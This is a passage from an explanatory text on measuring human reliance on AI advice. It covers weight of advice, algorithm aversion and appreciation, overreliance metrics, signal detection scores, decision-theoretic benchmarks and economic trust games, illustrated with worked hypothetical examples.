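The delegation rate is the share of cases in which a person hands the task to the machine, as people did when they let the drone inspect the road. Measuring it doesn't require people to give their own answer first. People usually delegate before they see the machine's output, so the choice reflects their opinion of the system, whereas switching to the machine's answer also depends on how plausible that answer looks.

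### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers measure how far the person moved toward the advice. Harvey and Fischer did this in 1997 in a prediction task, and found that people shifted about 20% to 30% of the way to an advisor's estimate. Yaniv expressed the measure as a formula:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 110, the person has moved 10 of a possible 40 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two opinions, 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

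In Yaniv's experiment, students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5, the weight that treats both opinions equally. The advisors were about as accurate as the students on these questions, so most students took too little advice. The advice still cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight would have been 0.44, but that raising every weight by 0.17 would have made the estimates only slightly more accurate, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

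The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, so the average weight describes only disagreements. The weight can also mislead when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who first says 138, hears 140 and settles on 142 gets a weight of 2, as if the advice had influenced them very strongly.

Weights also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when people overshoot the advice or move away from it. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 140, a final estimate of 150 gives a weight of 1.25, and one of 90 gives −0.25. In Yaniv's data, the final estimate lay between the first estimate and the advice in over 95% of cases. Logg and colleagues, like many researchers, set values above 1 to 1 and negative values to 0. This keeps a few odd answers from dominating the average, but it also treats people who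 moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

A more serious problem is that an average weight may not describe anyone. If three people keep their first estimates and a fourth fully adopts the advice, the average is 0.25, although no one moved a quarter of the way. The weights in Yaniv's experiment partly fit this pattern. After rounding, 58% were 0.3 or less, 22% were 0.7 or more, and only 20% lay in between. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, likewise notes that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases.

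Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore model advice-taking in two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only in the last case chooses a weight between 0 and 1. If *d* is the probability of declining, *a* the probability of adopting and *m* the average weight among compromises, then

average weight = *a* + (1 − *d* − *a*) × *m*

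Many combinations of individual weights produce the same average. If a warning label lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.3, everyone may have become a little more cautious, or a few people may have stopped reading the advice. A company would want to know which before keeping the label.

Weight of advice also depends on how far the advice is from a person's first estimate. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave students advice that was near to, moderately far from or far from their first estimates. Among the more knowledgeable students, the weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.27 for moderately far advice and 0.17 for far advice, while the others showed no clear trend. People could therefore give different weights to two AI systems they regard equally highly if one system's advice is further from their own estimates.

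### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

These measures were central to a long dispute about whether people resist advice from machines. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that simple statistical rules predicted better than human experts, but the experts didn't believe it. For decades, the evidence that people distrust algorithms consisted largely of anecdotes like this.

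Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested the idea with a paid delegation choice. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's results instead, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

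Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. This held in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including two where human forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error. Across their studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts had watched the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a human forecaster's mistakes, which were usually larger, did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

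The participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Defenders of behavioral measures can cite this result, because the bets revealed a preference that the ratings did not.

Logg and colleagues reached what looked like the opposite conclusion by measuring weight of advice. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. This was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the experimenters could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Similar gaps appeared when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21)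 and how a stranger would rate a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average these researchers expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst's experiments the people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Dietvorst's participants also mostly chose between the model and themselves, while Logg compared two advisors. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues reused one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks without showing anyone past results. Participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate 88% of the time, but over their own only 66% of the time, so some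 of what looks like distrust of machines is attachment to one's own opinion.

People who show "appreciation" can still take too little of the algorithm's advice. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the human advice came from one earlier participant and the algorithm's from 314. People gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34 against 0.24. But a single peer's opinion should get a weight of about 0.5 and the average of 314 opinions nearly 1, so people underused the algorithm's advice more than the peer's. A group of 70 national security professionals showed no preference for the algorithm. They heavily discounted advice from both sources, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had the algorithm's advice.

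Later studies have mostly examined when each pattern occurs. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a recent paper, calls resistance to AI advice "neither universal nor stable." The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for advice tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

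The preference for AI was also stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behavior. Another meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from a human, while people who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. Both results suggest that people favor AI more when they judge it than when they have to act on its advice, and that surveys may overstate how readily they will use it. The evidence is indirect, because studies of behavior may also differ from studies of attitudes in their tasks and participants. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also sorts outcomes only into attitudes and behavior, so the comparison can't separate delegation from weight of advice, which had given such different impressions in 2015 and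 2019.

The early experiments are also weak evidence about trust in current AI, because their algorithms couldn't explain their advice, answer questions or respond to objections. Dietvorst's was a statistical formula, and Logg's was an average labeled as an algorithm's advice.

### One act, several causes

The inverse problem applies to advice-taking too, since people may take advice out of self-doubt, haste or indifference. Okamura and Yamada accept part of this. In their model, a person delegates when

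estimated chance that the machine succeeds > estimated chance of succeeding oneself

so delegation reveals only which estimate is higher. Someone who gives the drone a 60% chance and herself 50% will delegate, while someone who gives the drone 85% and himself 90% will not, though he trusts it far more than she does.

In an experiment with 206 people, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and the rest under stricter rules. Fewer people chose the model under the easy rule. Their confidence in the model was about the same as in the other groups (2.84 versus 2.73 on a five-point scale), but they had more confidence in themselves (3.20 versus 2.67). Anyone who used these choices to measure trust in the model would have wrongly concluded that the easy rule reduced it.

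A good experimental design can rule out some reasons for taking advice other than trust. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same number but randomly assigned people to be told it came from either an algorithm or other people. Haste and self-doubt should therefore have been about equally common in both groups, so any difference in how much weight they gave the advice must have come from what they believed about its source. This design supports comparisons between groups, but it doesn't show why any one person took the advice.

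Indifference is harder to rule out, because someone who wants to finish quickly can retype the first estimate, for a weight of 0, or copy the advice, for a weight of 1. In the drone experiment, letting the machine inspect the road was also less work, so some of the people the software classed as trusting too much may have just been saving effort. Researchers usually pay for accuracy to discourage this, but the sums are small. Yaniv paid about 30 cents an answer, and Logg and colleagues often offered tickets in a raffle for $10.

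Response times can separate some of the causes. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which people agreed with algorithmic and human advice equally often but took longer to accept the algorithm's. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. The threshold was higher for algorithmic advice, so people wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. The source of the advice would have appeared to make no difference if the researchers had measured only how often people agreed.

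### Whether asking for a first answer changes the result

The two-step procedure may also change what it measures. People who have just typed an estimate may feel committed to it, or may have thought harder about the problem than they otherwise would. Some designers ask for a first answer in order to make people think before they see the AI's output, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides some evidence that the effect is small. Students estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other students' estimates. In the first study, one group gave their own estimates before seeing five others, and kept them unchanged in 52.5% of cases. A comparison group saw only a letter in place of the food's name, so they could not form their own opinion and had to rely on the other estimates. Their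 average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the first group.

In the second study, nobody gave a first estimate, but students who knew the food's name still had a larger average error than those who didn't (again 76 versus 66). Typing an answer therefore doesn't seem to have caused the stubbornness. People apparently form an opinion as soon as they understand the question, and favor advice close to it.

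This is only partly reassuring, because the advice came from people, and the students had warmed up by answering five questions on their own, which may have got them into the habit of forming their own answers. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary may have no opinion before the summary appears. Asking that person for a first answer could create resistance that wouldn't arise in ordinary use. Spillner and colleagues have compared one-step and two-step procedures. Researchers can also leave out the first answer and compare people who saw the advice with a separate group who didn't. This shows how far the advice moved the group, but not which people changed their minds.

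### The trust fall

In most of these experiments, bad advice costs people a few cents. Researchers at Stanford University wanted a test in which trusting a machine would feel dangerous, and based it on the team-building exercise in which a person falls backward into colleagues' arms. They put 42 people in a driving simulator with an automated car. Over five situations, such as a closed lane and a red light, the drivers learned what the car could and couldn't handle. Then another vehicle cut in front of them. The car would always avoid the collision on its own, so a driver who left the controls alone was showing trust.

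Thirty of the 42 drivers intervened, and half of those 30 said afterward that they had expected the car to handle the situation. The researchers were looking for this kind of mismatch between what people say and what they do. But the test did not clearly distinguish a more capable car from a less capable one. Eight of 21 drivers left the controls alone in the more capable car, compared with four of 21 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings on questions adapted from Jian's scale did not differ significantly either.

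The researchers see the speed of the response as an advantage because drivers react before they can deliberate. But that speed also makes the response hard to interpret. A passenger may press an imaginary brake pedal even beside a driver she has trusted for years, and grabbing the wheel may be the same kind of reflex. Repeating the test might help tell reflex from distrust, but after the first time the driver knows the car will stop.

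## The case for scoring reliance against correct answers

Measures of advice-taking show how much people follow an AI system's advice, but not whether they should, so some researchers score each decision to accept or reject advice against the correct answer.

Trust questionnaires alone also can't show whether people's trust is appropriate. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with what a system can do. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because judging whether a rise in trust is appropriate requires knowing how good the system is.

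Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why earlier researchers often aimed only to get people to accept advice more often. Many of these researchers assumed that the advice was perfect, or studied advisers who mainly wanted their advice accepted, such as people selling financial products. That aim makes little sense when the adviser makes mistakes and the user could catch some of them.

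### Two users with the same switch rate

Suppose that users A and B each answer the same 100 yes-no questions in the two-step procedure, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They give the same first answers, and neither changes an answer that the AI confirms. Their first answers match the AI's on 60 questions, and 50 of these shared answers are right. On the other 40 questions, the AI is right on 25 and the users' first answers are right on 15. Each user therefore gets 65 right alone, and the AI gets 75.

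User A switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 25 cases where the AI is right and in 2 of the 15 where it is wrong. User B switches in 12 of the 25 and 8 of the 15. Both have a switch rate of 50% and an agreement rate of 80%, but A finishes with 81 right answers and B with 69. A scores higher than either A or the AI would have alone, which researchers call complementary performance. B would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer.

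### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed studies that score reliance this way and found three views on how to label the combinations. The last two columns below show how often each combination occurs for users A and B.

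| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 7 | 13 |
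| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance | 18 | 12 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance | 2 | 8 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 13 | 7 |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted | detrimental underreliance | 0 | 0 |
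| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance | 50 | 50 |

Under the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has overrelied, whatever their first answer was and even if they had already made the same mistake alone.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who count only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. Like the switch rate, this view excludes initial agreement, which is not evidence of reliance. It is doubtful that abandoning an answer the AI has just confirmed involves reliance either.

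The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Cabitza and colleagues, labels all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Someone who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial overreliance" in this view, although the traditional view labels this appropriate reliance.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that met their criteria. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The review excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often research on AI advice scores reliance against correct answers.

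Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, and 20 used lay participants, mostly crowd workers. People need some knowledge of a subject to recognize bad advice about it, so a low score from crowd workers judging unfamiliar material may be weak evidence of how a specialist would use the same system.

### One name for several rates

Under the traditional view, the two kinds of error have simple rates:

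overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

User A accepts 12 of the AI's 25 wrong answers, for an overreliance rate of 48%, and rejects 7 of its 75 right ones, for an underreliance rate of 9%. User B's rates are 72% and 17%. But in 10 of A's 12 cases, A had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between wrong advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and wrong advice that repeats a mistake the doctor would have made anyway.

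Raees and Papangelis give different formulas, which divide by the number of cases where the person and the AI first disagreed:

overreliance = right first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer / all initial disagreements

underreliance = wrong final answers despite right advice / all initial disagreements

accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers / all initial disagreements

For user A, these are 5%, 17.5% and 77.5%, and for user B, 20%, 32.5% and 47.5%. In a yes-no task the three always add up to 100%, so the third can be calculated from the other two.

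A researcher could also divide A's two harmful switches by the 15 cases in which such a switch was possible, which gives 13%. User A's overreliance rate is 5%, 13% or 48%, depending on the formula, so two studies that both report a rate of 20% may have found very different behavior.

Researchers also disagree about when acceptance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria in use, and users A and B fare differently under each:

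- People accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. Both users fail this test, since they end up agreeing with the AI on 80% of questions and it is right on 75%.
- People accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Both users pass. A accepts 48% of the wrong suggestions and 91% of the right ones, and B accepts 72% and 83%.
- People accept wrong suggestions that replace a right answer more often than right suggestions that replace a wrong one. Only B fails, with 53% against 48%.

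Only the last criterion distinguishes users who benefit from the AI's advice from users who would do better to accept all of it. It is also the only one that requires users to give an answer before they see the advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of scores. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance covers the reverse:

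relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

User A scores 18/25, or .72, on relative AI reliance and 13/15, or .87, on relative self-reliance. User B scores .48 and .47. The scores also account for the difference in results:

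right final answers = 50 + 25 × relative AI reliance + 15 × relative self-reliance

This gives 50 + 18 + 13 = 81 for A and 50 + 12 + 7 = 69 for B. The weights of 25 and 15 are the numbers of each kind of disagreement, so a gain in relative AI reliance adds more to the total here than an equal gain in relative self-reliance. With a worse AI, the gain in relative self-reliance would add more.

Reporting the two scores separately can reveal a trade-off that a single score would hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested different ways of explaining an AI's advice. People who saw explanations with examples had 0.3% to 32.9% higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations pointed to features of the case. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who got no explanation. The examples seem to have made the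 advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

Either score can mislead on its own. Someone who never changes an answer has perfect relative self-reliance, and someone who always takes the advice has perfect relative AI reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily this can happen. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them 12 cents for each correct decision. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

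| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 4.45 |
| Verdict and highlights | 38.9% | 69.5% | 4.40 |

The highlights produced a barely significant increase in relative AI reliance and had no significant effect on relative self-reliance or trust. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% in the first row as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the same people rejected 70.4% of the correct advice that contradicted them. They were apparently reluctant to change any answer, which looked like good judgment when the AI was wrong.

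Perfect reliance also does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, accept those answers, and sort the other images themselves. The AI's help raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, so their final accuracy differs only because of their own skill.

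### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell reluctance from good judgment. The theory describes how people or machines decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) follows Langer and colleagues in applying it to AI advice, with right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise.

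Suppose that contrary advice varies in how convincing a person finds it. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is convincing too, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The person accepts any advice convincing enough to pass a threshold.

Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which uses the theory to study people working with alarm-like systems, measures *d*′ in standard deviations of the curves. At a *d*′ of 0, a person can't tell right advice from wrong. The position of the threshold, *c*, is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

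Researchers calculate both numbers from the hit rate (the share of correct advice the person accepts) and the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong advice the person accepts). If they count only disagreements, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 minus relative self-reliance.

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2

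Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(.50) is 0 and *z*(.84) is about 1.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | .72 | .13 | 0.58 − (−1.11) ≈ 1.7 | 0.26 |
| User B | .48 | .53 | −0.05 − 0.08 ≈ −0.1 | −0.02 |

User A discriminates well. User B does no better than tossing a coin at every disagreement, and the slightly negative value is well within what chance would produce. The AI was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, and a person with A's discrimination and no leaning either way would have switched in about 23 of them. A, like B, switched in only 20, which is why A's *c* is positive.

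If a manager urged user A to trust the AI more, and *c* fell to −0.5 while *d*′ stayed the same, the hit rate would rise to about .91 and the false-alarm rate to about .36. Relative AI reliance would look much better and relative self-reliance much worse, although A would be no better or worse at recognizing errors.

For the hotel experiment, the same calculation on the group averages gives a *d*′ of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, so neither group was very good at telling good advice from bad.

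*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another when the advice came with explanations. But the explanations did not increase acceptance significantly more for right advice than for wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will increase how often they rely on it appropriately.

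Berger and colleagues applied the theory to ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they took its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages imply a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means weak discrimination and a strong tendency to reject advice. That tendency is surprising given how much researchers in this field worry about overreliance. However, in most of these datasets people either answered alone first or belonged to a separate group that worked without the AI, and answering first may make people more stubborn.

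The two quantities suggest different remedies. In one dataset about fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. According to Berger and colleagues, people would have gained a good deal there just by taking more advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so people needed to get better at spotting which advice was good, and taking more advice would not have been enough. A designer can't tell from a switch rate which of these problems users have.

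Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In simulations with the same data, this was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They attribute the gain to people's weak discrimination and their reluctance to take advice. The averages suggest that reluctance mattered more. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.5, barely above the 0.4 for people who received advice. The second person's main advantage was apparently having no earlier answer to defend. This calculation is rough because averages over ten datasets can hide large differences between them.

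### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting accepted errors can lead researchers to the wrong diagnosis. User B, for example, would have got 75 answers right by accepting all of the AI's advice, which suggests that B relied on it too little. But counting errors makes overreliance look like the bigger problem, because 18 of B's 31 wrong final answers repeat the AI's mistakes and 13 reject its correct advice.

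Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
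- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The restricted benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but free to choose in which cases.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of answers. Guo and colleagues express a person's losses as fractions of it:

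reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

For users A and B, the baseline is the AI's score of 75. If the ideal decision-maker can tell who is right in every disagreement, the benchmark is 90, because the user and the AI are both wrong on 10 questions. If the decision-maker is allowed to accept the AI's answer in only 20 of the 40 disagreements, they have to give up 5 of its 25 right answers, so the restricted benchmark is 85.

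| | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 81 | 5/15 = .33 | 4/15 = .27 |
| User B | 69 | 5/15 = .33 | 16/15 = 1.07 |

Both users relied on the AI slightly too little and lost the same amount as a result. They differed only in their losses from poor discrimination, and B's loss was larger than the entire available gain.

Measuring lost payoff also shows when relying on the AI too much or too little does no harm. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and nothing about a case indicates which of them is right, someone who sides with the AI in 10% of disagreements does as well as someone who sides with it in 90%. A study that compared only the rates would wrongly conclude that one of them uses the AI better.

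Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people law school admission test questions, along with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted too much advice, but this hurt their results very little. Accepting advice in the wrong cases hurt their results far more, so lowering their general trust in the AI would have helped little.

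In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the participants' answers. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss.

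The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction along with the case. People who predicted first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. This supports the concern that the two-step procedure changes the behavior it measures.

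The framework has limits, some of which Guo and colleagues point out. It treats every decision as a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where people can compromise between their own answer and the AI's. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

The benchmark is also hard to calculate. When each case is a unique text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right about that text. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two estimates. The upper one assumes that the ideal decision-maker always knows whether the person or the AI is right. For the lower one, they group similar cases and check whether the person or the AI does better in each group. They use the upper estimate for their main results and report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

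### When the right answer is unknown

Researchers can calculate these scores only if they know the right answers. In an experiment, they can often choose tasks whose answers are known. The fake hotel reviews, for example, came from crowd workers hired to write them, so the researchers knew which ones were fake. Outside the laboratory, an employer can have experts check a sample of decisions, or wait for the outcome, such as whether someone is rearrested.

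Defenders can add that any measure of overreliance, including a questionnaire, requires known answers, because nobody can tell whether a person was wrong to take advice without knowing whether the advice was right. But this requirement influences which tasks researchers study. Raees and Papangelis note that most work on appropriate reliance involves sorting cases into fixed categories, whereas many requests to generative AI have no single correct answer.

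### When the AI rarely makes mistakes

A good AI makes few mistakes, so researchers have few chances to see how people respond to its errors. User A's relative self-reliance of .87 is based on 15 cases. Its 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation, runs from about .62 to .96, while User B's runs from about .25 to .70. The intervals overlap even though each person answered 100 questions. The number of error trials is therefore central to planning a study.

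Having few cases also causes problems for signal detection. If a user rejects all 15 pieces of wrong advice, the false-alarm rate is 0 and *d*′ is infinite. Researchers usually add a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, a user who rejects all the wrong advice has a false-alarm rate of about 3% over 15 cases but 10% over four, so the user with fewer cases gets a lower *d*′ for the same behavior.

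Schemmer and colleagues dealt with the shortage by choosing the 16 reviews so that their AI, which was right about 86% of the time overall, was right on only half of them. Each person's relative self-reliance still depended on about four reviews, because people's first answers were right little more than half the time. The averages over 100 people are much steadier than the individual scores.

Adding extra errors also changes the task. In ordinary use, if an AI is right 86% of the time and people are right 55% of the time, someone who can't spot the AI's mistakes would do well to accept all its advice. In the experiment, accepting everything would have led to a relative self-reliance of 0 and accuracy no better than guessing. Participants didn't know the AI's accuracy and got no feedback during the main task, so they had little chance to notice its unusually high error rate. Oversampling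 errors helps researchers measure how well people tell good advice from bad, but it doesn't show how much they would overrely on the same AI at work.

### When good judgment has a bad outcome

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how decisions turn out. They imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI recommends approving both, and the lender agrees. One borrower repays the loan and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender relied on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelied in the other, although the lender could not have told the two applications apart.

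Fok and Weld give another example, in which a person who is right 60% of the time accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the advice turns out to be wrong. They call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, accepting advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, which is close to calibrated deference.

What someone should expect depends on what they know. A person who knows only that the AI has usually done better should always defer to it. If they also know where it tends to fail, they should override it there, as an experienced photographer normally relies on a camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow.

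Researchers who score outcomes can reply that luck matters less over many cases. User A answered correctly in 31 of the 40 disagreements. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do at least that well only about once in 3,000 attempts, so A's record is very unlikely to be luck.

However, more cases do not help with errors nobody could have foreseen. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, people should always accept its advice if it performs better than they do on average, and never accept it if it performs worse. They designed their scores for systems whose errors are at least partly recognizable, and consider a perfect score on both measures a mostly theoretical goal.

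Guo and colleagues' framework is meant to grade the strategy, because its ideal decision-maker acts on probabilities. But the upper estimate of the benchmark assumes that this decision-maker knows whether the human or the AI is right each time, so the score again depends on outcomes. A lender who approved a loan that later defaulted would score worse than an ideal lender who knew it would default. The lower estimate avoids much of this problem by comparing groups of similar cases, but the result then depends on which cases the researchers treat as similar.

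## The case for trust games played for money

Economists often measure trust by giving people money and letting them hand some of it to someone who is free to keep it. They treat the amount handed over as a sign of trust, so the method needs no advice or correct answers. They consider this better evidence than what people say because, in their view, people show trust when they risk something on another's choice.

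This work began with studies of trust between people. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, cite evidence that economies grow faster in countries where people report more trust. Much of that research relied on survey questions such as one from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. Glaeser and colleagues found the question vague. Respondents may differ in whom they count as "most people," what they think trusting someone involves, and how honestly they answer. Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2002), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, add that saying you would pay to save an endangered species is different from actually paying.

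An incentivized measure pays people according to what they choose, which gives them a reason to choose what they really want. In a trust game, the payment also depends on a second person's decision.

### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the standard trust game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). They put people in two rooms, paired each person with an anonymous partner in the other room, and gave everyone $10. The sender in each pair could pass any whole number of dollars to the receiver, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The receiver could then return any part of the tripled money, or none.

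sender's earnings = 10 − amount sent + amount returned

receiver's earnings = 10 + 3 × amount sent − amount returned

If the sender passes $6, the receiver gets $18. If the receiver then returns $9, the sender ends with $13 and the receiver with $19, so both do better than if the sender had passed nothing. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender ends with $4 and the receiver with $28.

Each pair played once, and not even the experimenters could connect a decision to a name, so receivers didn't have to worry about their reputation or punishment. If both players cared only about their own money, the receiver would return nothing, and the sender, knowing this, would send nothing. The pair would leave with a total of $20 instead of the $40 they could have had.

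In the experiment itself, though, 30 of the 32 senders passed some money and five passed all of it, according to EconPort's teaching summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They sent an average of $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or less, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. Senders got back $4.66 on average, for an average loss of 50 cents.

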